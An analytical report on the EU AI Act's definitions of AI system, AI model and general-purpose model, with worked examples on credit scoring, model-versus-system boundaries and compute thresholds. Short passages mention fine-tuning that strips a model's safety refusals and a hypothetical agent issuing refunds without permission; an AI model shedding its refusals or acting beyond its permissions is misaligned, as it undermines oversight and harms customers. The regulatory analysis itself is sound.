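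The chess program uses an algorithm called minimax. It looks ahead a few moves, scores each resulting position, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies scoring +3 and −5, and another allows replies scoring +1 and 0. The worst outcomes are −5 and 0, so the program plays the second move. A programmer wrote the scoring rule, which might count the pieces left on each side, and the program learned nothing from data.

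The Commission excludes this program from the definition as a classical heuristic. But nine paragraphs earlier, it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that enable inference. It also says its understanding of inference does not contradict ISO's, which includes drawing conclusions from rules. These statements are hard to reconcile. The OECD would count the program as an AI system, since it treats Deep Blue's search as reasoning. Russell and Norvig also teach minimax as a basic AI method.

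No significant legal duty depends on how the law classifies a chess program, but the inconsistency could matter when organisations use search methods to schedule staff or allocate scarce places. The exclusion would not fit a program that has learned its scoring rule from data, as current versions of the chess engine Stockfish have.

A chatbot built on a language model is an AI system on any of these views. It has learned from text to predict the next token, which is one of the Commission's examples of machine learning, and it generates content. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Some companies also use the word "chatbot" for a menu that shows a prepared answer when a customer presses a button. Such a menu does only basic data processing, so the disclosure duty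 should not apply to it.

### The credit score

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It first adds up a weighted score and then converts the score into a probability:

z = −4 + 3 × (debt as a share of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant whose debt is half of their income and who has missed two payments gets z = −4 + 1.5 + 1.6 = −0.9, which gives a default probability of about 29%. With one missed payment instead of two, the probability would be about 15%. In this invented example, people chose the two variables. An algorithm then searched for the values of the numbers −4, 3 and 0.8 that made the defaults and repayments in past loan records most probable. The numbers stay fixed once the lender starts using the score.

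The Act's high-risk obligations can apply to software that uses this formula only if the software counts as an AI system. AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance confirms this includes scoring for consumer loans and mortgages. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that insurers use the same kind of method to underwrite life and health cover, and that an exclusion would remove from the Act many systems that would otherwise face the high-risk obligations.

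In the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), financial associations described logistic regression and decision trees as traditional, straightforward statistics. In *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission's departments then disagreed about whether logistic regression should be in scope, which delayed the guidelines. A day later, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks had asked. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower reading.

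#### What the guidelines exclude

The published text may not exclude credit scores. The relevant sentence covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". ICCL reads this as excluding only tools that make such methods run better. It points out that the Commission contrasts improving computational performance with adjusting a system's "decision making models", and argues that a regression used to make decisions about people belongs in the second category. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission was probably referring to systems that speed up the calculation of regressions.

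The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for the country's banks and insurers, disagrees with ICCL and says the guidelines explicitly place logistic regression itself out of scope. The Commission's next sentence supports the banks' reading, because it says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. But all the examples that follow support ICCL's reading, because each concerns a learned component that makes some other calculation faster. The disputed sentence also wrongly describes logistic regression as an optimisation method, when it is a model that developers fit by optimisation.

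#### What the Act supports

The Commission reads the definition narrowly because recital 12 distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software. The history of the text partly supports this reading, since legislators removed "statistical approaches" from the definition. But they kept machine learning, and logistic regression is both a statistical approach and a machine learning method. Villalobos-Quesada cites Russell and Norvig among those who treat it as machine learning, although other writers dispute that it is "advanced" enough to be AI.

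ICCL's best argument also comes from recital 12. According to the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. A credit score learns its weights from labelled examples. The Commission describes supervised learning in the same terms in explaining spam filters, and a developer could well build one with logistic regression. The recital's exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons" doesn't apply, because no person chose the weights.

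The German associations reply that a regression is transparent, since one can read off the effect of each variable, reproduce every result and audit the model. They add that banks already validate such models under financial supervision. They accept that a regression could be part of an AI system if, for example, other components kept generating new variables for it and retraining it. But they would still exclude a regression that is only a step in a longer process, if no other component materially affects how the system decides.

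These are good reasons for lighter duties, but not for placing the model outside the definition. The Act's definition of an AI system makes adaptiveness optional and does not mention transparency. Many neural networks are also fixed after training and can return the same answer every time. The associations use the same reasoning to exclude classical expert systems in health insurance from the definition, although the Commission names expert systems as an AI technique.

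Transparency doesn't guarantee fair results either. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The logistic regression had no access to sensitive attributes, yet a marginalised group received favourable outcomes at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. A neural network was less equal, with a ratio of 0.58, but more accurate. It had a 0.792 chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 0.734 for the regression.

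This data comes from one lender. The more complex model did more harm, which is consistent with the banks' argument. But the simple model already produced the kind of disparity that the high-risk rules are meant to address, so a definition that excludes it is under-inclusive in Schuett's terms.

Exempting simple methods could also encourage evasion. Meinel and colleagues warn of regulatory arbitrage where rule-based software contains the results of statistics or machine learning. A lender could train a model, convert its weights into a points table and have a programmer enter it as fixed rules. In use, the software would look just like the tax calculator. The Commission's attention to the building phase partly addresses this, since the lender derived the points from data, but a regulator would have to know where the table came from.

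Meinel and colleagues similarly argue that technically simple software can have high-risk outcomes, using the example of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. They would identify AI systems by their "limited controllability" instead of their technical complexity. That might be a better rule for a future law, but it would require a test for limited controllability, and a transparent credit score might still fall outside the definition.

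Villalobos-Quesada applied the seven elements to a real system, a logistic regression called SPIDeRR that estimates a person's probability of having a rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. SPIDeRR clearly met four of the elements and clearly lacked adaptiveness. It inferred during development, when it derived its weights from patients' answers, but its inference in use was so limited that a person could do the calculation by hand. She found that it matched none of the Commission's examples of excluded software, and she reached no firm conclusion on whether it was an AI system.

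She hesitates partly because it is unclear how to weigh the two phases. The Commission does not require each element to be present throughout, which makes it hard to argue that use should count for more because the Act regulates products on the market. Under the text of the Act, both SPIDeRR and the credit score are therefore more likely than not to be AI systems. A lender could still defend the opposite conclusion by relying on one badly written paragraph in the guidelines.

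### Who settles the question

Because the guidelines are not binding, a national regulator could treat a lender's credit-scoring software as an AI system, and the lender would have to persuade a court that the regulator was wrong.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it does not appear to have ruled on the definition yet. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two pending references from national courts, both about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Smith doubts that either can succeed on that basis for now. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports a more relevant question from a Bulgarian court, which asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert has entered. To answer fully, the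 Court might have to decide whether such software is an AI system.

The Commission may also change its interpretation. The European Commission promised to update the guidelines in light of practical experience in the notice that accompanied them, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025). By April 2026 the German associations had seen "indications" that the EU's AI Office might extend its interpretation to common statistical methods, though they cite no document. They also report that some national supervisors have had difficulty with the interpretation. A month later, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still referred readers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system".

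Companies have to classify their software. *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that financial firms still struggle to map their systems, decide which are AI, and determine where one system ends and the next begins. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system*, by the law firm Matheson, says that it remains unclear when basic computation becomes AI.

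Villalobos-Quesada quotes a Dutch non-governmental organisation that advises erring on the side of caution. She warns that this may lead organisations to treat simple statistics as AI, and her research group has already noticed overly cautious interpretations of the definition.

Lenders have some time, since the high-risk rules start only in December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. Lenders should still at least record how they built each scoring model, because any later argument about inference will depend on it.

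For most other software, misclassification has few consequences. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements under the Act. This leaves out the duty to support AI literacy, which is light but applies to any AI system.

### How researchers and policy documents defined AI in 2019

The dispute over logistic regression is partly about whether the law should use the term "AI" as researchers do. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues measured how far policy documents differed from researchers' usage just before the current definitions spread. They surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, mostly through academic mailing lists, and kept 98 respondents from the first survey and 86 from the second. They also analysed 40 English-language policy documents published by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations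 between 2017 and 2019. They sorted both sets of definitions into Russell and Norvig's four categories and called the two rational ones "ideal".

In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred an example definition of the ideal kind, such as one describing AI as a system that takes actions to achieve specific goals, but 57% of the definitions in policy documents emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues checked this by searching for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

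The result for researchers is more reliable than a single survey would be, because both surveys agreed and the team repeated them with respondents recruited through social media and personal contacts. The definitions that researchers wrote themselves are the weakest evidence, since only 18 people supplied one and the two coders initially agreed on the category of just 56% of them. The policy sample also consists largely of ethics guidelines and strategy papers, which needed a precise boundary less than a statute does.

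The finding no longer describes official definitions accurately. The OECD, ISO, the Council of Europe and the EU all define an AI system by what it does with inputs, outputs and objectives, without comparing it with a person. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 wording as a definition that fitted researchers' views and that officials could apply. Some definitions still refer to humans, including those in an older US list that a White House memorandum used in 2025. Only a new count could show whether such comparisons remain common in strategy papers.

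Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on likeness to humans would draw regulators' attention to hypothetical future machines and away from products already in use. The first part of that worry is now dated, since software that converses and writes programs is an ordinary product. Simpler systems could still be overlooked, however, because even a functional definition can miss them if officials interpret "infer" narrowly enough.

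Following researchers' judgments would not settle every case either. In the first survey, Krafft and colleagues described six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI. Researchers largely agreed that Apple's assistant Siri (93%), automated licence plate readers (80%) and software that compares booking photographs (74%) were. Only 11% said the same of an infrared camera, and nobody said it of binoculars. But they split over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% classified as AI.

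## Deciding where the model ends and the system begins

A company that sells an AI system also has to know who is responsible for each part of it, because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the EU's AI Office, explain its capabilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A system provider's duties depend on what the product does. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are talking to AI, and providers of high-risk systems must have risk management, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment in place.

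The boundary also affects what a safety test shows. Suppose a laboratory sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a model, which answers 200 of them. The developer then sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks 180 of those answers. The failure rate is 20% for the model and 2% for the chatbot, so the chatbot's rate would understate the risk for a firm that licenses the model without the filter. Testing only the model can also understate a system's risk, if the developer adds instructions that make the model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse.

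### What the Act says about models

The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", even though its definition of a general-purpose AI model begins with the words "an AI model". JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, a guide for companies, treats "AI model" as a separate category but says the Act essentially regulates only AI systems and general-purpose models.

Legislators wanted the notions of model and system "set apart" for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97*, part of the AI Act's preamble reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital calls models "essential components of AI systems" that become systems only when someone adds further components, and its only example of such a component is a user interface. This implies that the interface lies outside the model, but the recital does not address filters or stored instructions.

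A firm that builds its own model into its own product and sells only the product has still placed the model on the market, so it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this rule to chatbots on the web and to mobile apps. When one firm supplies the model and another builds the product, each is normally responsible for its own part. But if the model's developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and a second firm brings the model there inside a product, the second firm also becomes the model's provider.

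### Where the confusion came from

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected existing definitions to look for a usable boundary between the two. They searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 records and kept 37. They also searched laws, standards and policy documents, including Chinese ones, by hand. In total, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some counted twice.

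Most of the official definitions originate in the OECD's 2019 work, which drew on Russell and Norvig's textbook. In that textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot that can't see into a closed fridge could use a model to predict that the food inside is spoiling. The model only predicts, and another part of the robot decides what to do.

The OECD kept this division in 2019. A model represented the system's environment, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two under the name "AI model" to simplify its framework. Its diagram now showed the model turning inputs into outputs, while its text still described a representation of the environment. By 2024 the OECD was using "model" in five ways, including for a component of a system, a representation, and any function from inputs to outputs. It had broadened the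 term partly to cover systems that learn which action to take without representing their environment.

Sun and colleagues argue that language models no longer fit the older meaning of "model" as a representation of something. Pre-training makes a network a model of its training text. Fine-tuning makes it a less faithful one, since it produces offensive language far less often than such language appears in the text, but people don't consider it any less of a model. This is a good argument, and it explains why the recital's word "component" fits current usage better than ISO's entry for "model", which still describes a representation.

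The counts are less reliable than the history. Sun and colleagues read only previews or excerpts of some paywalled standards, and they acknowledge that many of the definitions they counted copy or paraphrase others. Still, these problems probably don't explain a gap as wide as 83 to 43.

### A boundary around the trained parameters

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define an AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture". By architecture they mean the exact specification of the calculations that use the parameters. Without it, the parameters could not be used to compute anything. An AI system is one or more models, an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

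They also count trained parts as one model if the parts jointly produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to an existing network, therefore belongs to the model. So do all the "experts" in a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

These definitions don't apply to expert systems, which have no trained parameters. For other kinds of AI, Sun and colleagues offer a looser pair of definitions, in which the model is the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, but they don't recommend this pair for technical use.

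An airline might license a language model and build a customer-service agent on it. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, describes the refund policy. A filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. The agent can look up bookings and issue refunds, and it keeps notes on each customer between conversations.

| Part of the agent | Where it belongs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
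| Weights | Model | Nothing |
| System prompt | System | Whether changing it counts as modifying the model |
| Output filter | System | Whether a trained filter is part of the model |
| Tool access | System | Whether the tools themselves are inside the system |
| Memory | System | Whether the stored data is inside the system |

The system prompt has no trained parameters, so it is outside the model. Sun and colleagues waver over whether it is a component of the system or only an input, but the model's boundary is the same either way. They also discuss a scheme by Hacker and Holweg that lists system prompts among the "insubstantial" modifications of a model, and so treats rewriting the prompt as a minor change to the model.

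**Output filter.** A list of forbidden words is clearly part of the system. A filter that a developer trained to recognise abusive replies is harder to place. In Sun and colleagues' tables, such a filter may be part of the model, but they later call output filters system components. Their rule for joined parts suggests it is better to treat the filter as a second model inside the same system, because it can classify text without the language model.

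The EU's Code of Practice complicates this because it lists filtering as one way providers of the most capable models can reduce risk. A provider may therefore meet a duty concerning its model by adding a filter outside the model. The airline should check whether its licence includes that filter. It would help if providers stated in their documentation exactly where their model ends, a proposal that Sun and colleagues endorse.

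**Tool access.** The software that carries out a refund belongs to the system. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the airline's booking database does too. If it does, a wrong entry there is a fault in the AI system. Otherwise, it is a fault in the environment, which the system should be able to handle.

A model's ability to choose a tool and use it correctly comes largely from its weights. In its FAQ, the European Commission notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. Behaviour that appears only in an assembled system can therefore determine the model's legal classification.

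**Memory.** The customer notes are data, so they are outside the model. The open question about the database also applies to them. If the airline later trains the model on the notes, their content influences the weights and so changes the model.

The agent as a whole is an AI system on either view. The Commission says agents will usually be AI systems because they have an interface, and that they typically contain a general-purpose model. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

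### Three disputes about the boundary

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three legal disputes. In one, a Shanghai court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that explicit output was an inherent property of that model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the settings of the safety constraints. The developers have appealed.

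Sun and colleagues are only partly right that their definitions lead to the court's conclusion. The definitions count the developers' changes as part of the system, but they can't show how much those changes mattered. To find that out, one would have to send the same messages to the model without the developers' additions.

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority halted ChatGPT in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for using personal data in training. The service returned the next month, after OpenAI had added disclosures and ways for people to exercise their rights. The order applied to the service, although the training data had already shaped the model's parameters. OpenAI ran both the service and the model, but a company that had built a service on someone else's model could have changed only its disclosures, not the training.

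The third dispute concerns Clearview AI, which matches photographs against a database of billions of faces. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but left the company free to sell its recognition algorithm. Authorities in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the database itself, arguing that its numerical descriptions of faces are biometric data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed definitions don't settle that question. The definitions still make it easier to identify which part each authority was regulating, and therefore which company could comply if different companies owned the parts.

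### "Model" as a name for the whole product

Many people who write about AI use "model" for everything the customer gets. Companies use the word inconsistently in their own documents. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "System Card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is still a "Model Card", although it describes product-level safety filtering.

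Legal writing has the reverse problem of using "system" for "model". Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as the source for "general-purpose AI systems", though they quote it correctly two pages later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes an exemption for open-source "GPAI systems", but the exemption applies to models.

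This looseness can make a research finding ambiguous. Sun and colleagues cite work showing that a little fine-tuning can bypass a model's "safety guardrails". If these are refusals the model learned in training, they are in the weights, and anyone who can retrain the weights may be able to remove them. But Sun and colleagues also use "guardrails" for system components such as output filters. Fine-tuning leaves a separate filter in place, so a product that has one might still block the dangerous answers. The finding is about the model in the narrow sense, and one can't apply it to a deployed product without knowing what else the product contains.

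The line between model and system is harder to draw for agents. Suppose a study reports that "the model" issued refunds without permission. The cause could be the weights, a vague system prompt, or a refund tool that didn't require approval. Another agent with the same weights might be unable to issue refunds without permission.

### When a changed model counts as new

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one. For high-risk systems, the Act does have a test: anyone who makes a "substantial modification" becomes a provider. For models, the Commission's answer depends on who makes the change.

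The European Commission counts everything that the original provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the later versions are called. It chose this rule because it found no good way to separate important changes from unimportant ones. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the later deadline may also apply to a version released today if it comes from the same run as one of those models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, since that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

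The Commission's "model" is a family of versions, whereas Sun and colleagues' definition describes a particular set of parameters. If the weights change between versions, a safety test of one is weak evidence about the next, even when both are legally the same model. The Commission therefore expects providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

If another firm changes the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the firm used more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is:

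3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a developer trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND estimate (6 × parameters × tokens). A firm that retrains all the parameters would reach the threshold, one third of that compute, after about 5.2 trillion tokens. This would take about 37 days on ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use about one five-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

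Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes an earlier draft that set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This model would have crossed it after training on little more than a billion tokens, while a model with one billion parameters would have needed 500 billion. The Commission made the final criterion relative so that it treats large and small models alike.

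Several details can change the result:

- **Unknown compute.** If the firm can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the line for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on this model would then become a provider, though it would not if it knew the true figure. A developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for its customers.
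- **Error.** The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30%. An error of that size in the original figure would put the line anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **What to count.** For a model with systemic risk, the total includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data that the firm then discards. It excludes safety testing.
- **Who made the change.** Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over the weights. Control over the weights may then help decide which of them modified it.

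The model in this example is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes it has systemic risk. A firm whose modification crosses the line takes on the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission and assessing and reducing the risks. Its ordinary documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute is the right measure, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour sharply while a large amount may change little. A firm that removed this model's refusals with 10²¹ FLOP would be far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat it as a provider, because the underlying standard is a significant change and the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission also tells firms that they become providers only in exceptional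 circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third, so the firm would have reason to think it was not a provider.

The Commission justifies the rule by reasoning that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee many of the smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, and suggests that the provider should deal with them. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse to run a dangerous fine-tuning job, but one that publishes its weights has to consider such changes before release because it cannot take the weights back.

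## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

The AI Act regulates a model in its own right only if the model is general-purpose. The provider has further duties if the model also poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

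### The definition in Article 3(63)

The Act's definition gives as an example a model trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The Act introduces the example with "including where", so a model trained in some other way can also qualify.

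The model must display "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define this phrase. According to recital 97, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition should be based on a model's key functional characteristics, which suggests judging a model by what it does rather than by its size.

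The model must also be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This requirement concerns what the model can do, however it is used. If a publisher licenses a language model and uses it only to translate novels, the model is still general-purpose because it could also summarise contracts or write code. The Act does not specify how well a model has to perform or how to count tasks, so translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two.

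The model must also be one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". This condition rarely excludes a model, since most useful models meet it. Developers can build a speech transcription model into phones, hospital software and court recording equipment, though it does the same thing in all of them. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, summarises the whole definition as models that people can deploy for various purposes, which on its own would include the transcription model.

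A system that contains a general-purpose model must be assessed separately from the model. Under Recital 100 of the AI Act, it is a "general-purpose AI system" only if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. An AI museum guide that can answer only questions about the paintings would not qualify.

Finally, the definition excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

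### The Commission's working test

The European Commission decided that it could not list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have, because models and their uses vary too much. Its July 2025 guidelines use an "indicative criterion" instead. They treat a model as general-purpose if

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

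The second condition reflects the Commission's view that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of capabilities, but includes them because they can produce such varied content.

The Commission based its figure of 10²³ FLOP on recital 98. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as having significant generality and competently performing a wide range of tasks. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size and settled on that figure as typical.

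An earlier draft proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of its original examples had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but it decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore rose because of who had trained the small models, not because anyone had found that they lacked generality.

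The criterion is "not an absolute rule", as the European Commission puts it in its FAQ, and exceptions run in both directions. A model that meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, while a model that fails it may still be. Most of the guidelines' examples are exceptions of the first kind:

| Model in the guidelines | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
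|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that cannot do many tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Speech from text | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Sharpening or repairing images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes, since sung lyrics are speech | No |
| Sound effects, with incoherent speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
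| Chess, video games or weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The examples are not entirely consistent. The Commission says a model that sharpens photographs meets the criterion, but the model takes in an image, not text, so it doesn't do what the criterion describes. This doesn't change the result, because the model is out of scope either way. The treatment of the music generator matters more. If a model that can draw anything a user describes performs many distinct tasks, it is hard to see why one that can compose any song a user describes performs only one. Recital 99 also lists audio among the kinds of content that general-purpose models typically generate flexibly.

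Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, says the examples don't show how broad a model must be to count as general-purpose, and predicts that providers in doubtful cases will have to decide whether to ask the AI Office. The criticism is fair, because nearly all the examples concern models built for one job, which are easy to classify.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow for revision, and the Commission may later add benchmarks to the test. In May 2026, the official page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text.

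### A foundation model below the line

The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, this took

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is 16% below the threshold, so the criterion indicates that the model is not general-purpose. Researchers would readily call it a foundation model, their usual term for a broadly trained and adaptable model. Meta's own paper is titled *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models*.

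The result is fragile. Another 0.4 trillion tokens of training would take the model over the threshold, and further training by the same provider counts towards the total. The Commission also allows a 30% error, so the true compute behind a reported 8.4 × 10²² FLOP could be anywhere from about 5.9 × 10²² to 1.09 × 10²³ FLOP.

It is also hard to reconcile with recital 98, since the model has 7 billion parameters and the recital's figure is one billion. One could object that 2 trillion tokens is no longer "a large amount of data". A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and some of the Commission's reference models were trained on 36 trillion. But one of those reference models, with 3.8 billion parameters, used only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and so falls below the threshold it was used to help justify. Another exceeds the threshold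 with only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's billion. A third reached 10 trillion training tokens by repeating the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so it was trained on far less distinct text than Llama 2.

The 7-billion-parameter model is therefore probably general-purpose under the wording of the Act. It can answer questions, summarise, translate and write simple code, though not very well by current standards, and the recital suggests that lawmakers meant "competently" to be a low standard. The provider still has a reasonable defence in practice, because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its non-binding guidelines.

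### A transcription model above the line

The Commission offers a second way to estimate compute, from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose a company trains a speech transcription model on 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation. After about 23 days, the training has used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the indicative amount and nearly twelve times what the Llama 2 model used.

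The transcription model also outputs text, so it meets both conditions. It is still not general-purpose, because transcribing speech is one narrow ability, even in many languages. According to Orrick, the draft guidelines treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption. The final version doesn't say who has to prove that a model is an exception, but a provider would be wise to keep test results showing what the model can't do.

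The case becomes difficult if the model can also translate the recording, summarise it and answer questions about it. How the company built the model also matters. A provider's later versions of a model all count as the same model, so a company that made its transcriber by fine-tuning its own general language model might be unable to claim that the transcriber is a separate, narrow model.

### Training, ability and use

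Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several other terms for broadly capable AI, and the terms measure different things.

The term "foundation model" mainly describes how a model is trained. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hides the fact that these models are unfinished and need adapting before use. One of their main examples is BERT, a 2018 Google language model with at most 340 million parameters. Developers adapted BERT to many tasks, but it could do few of them without adaptation and wasn't built to generate text. It is a foundation model but almost certainly not a general-purpose model under the Act.

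The term "foundation model" can also cover a model for a single scientific field. Microsoft researchers describe Aurora as a foundation model for the Earth system. It has 1.3 billion parameters and forecasts weather, air pollution and ocean waves. The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models built specifically for weather or physical systems.

Some lawmakers have adopted the researchers' term "foundation model". The European Parliament used it in its 2023 draft of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 defines it in nearly the same words, as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Llama 2 would meet that definition, although California imposes duties only on developers of far larger models.

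*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to systems that can accomplish, or be adapted to accomplish, a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody intentionally and specifically trained them to do. This separates the two worked cases, since a transcriber does only what its developers trained it to do. The condition about untrained tasks suits current language models less well, because developers now deliberately train them on a huge variety of tasks. It would be odd if a model became less general-purpose each time its developer added a task to its training.

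The EU member states' draft of December 2022 covered systems that the provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition and translation, so it would have covered the transcription model. The final Act dropped the provider's intention from the definition, so a provider can't avoid the definition by advertising a broad model for one purpose.

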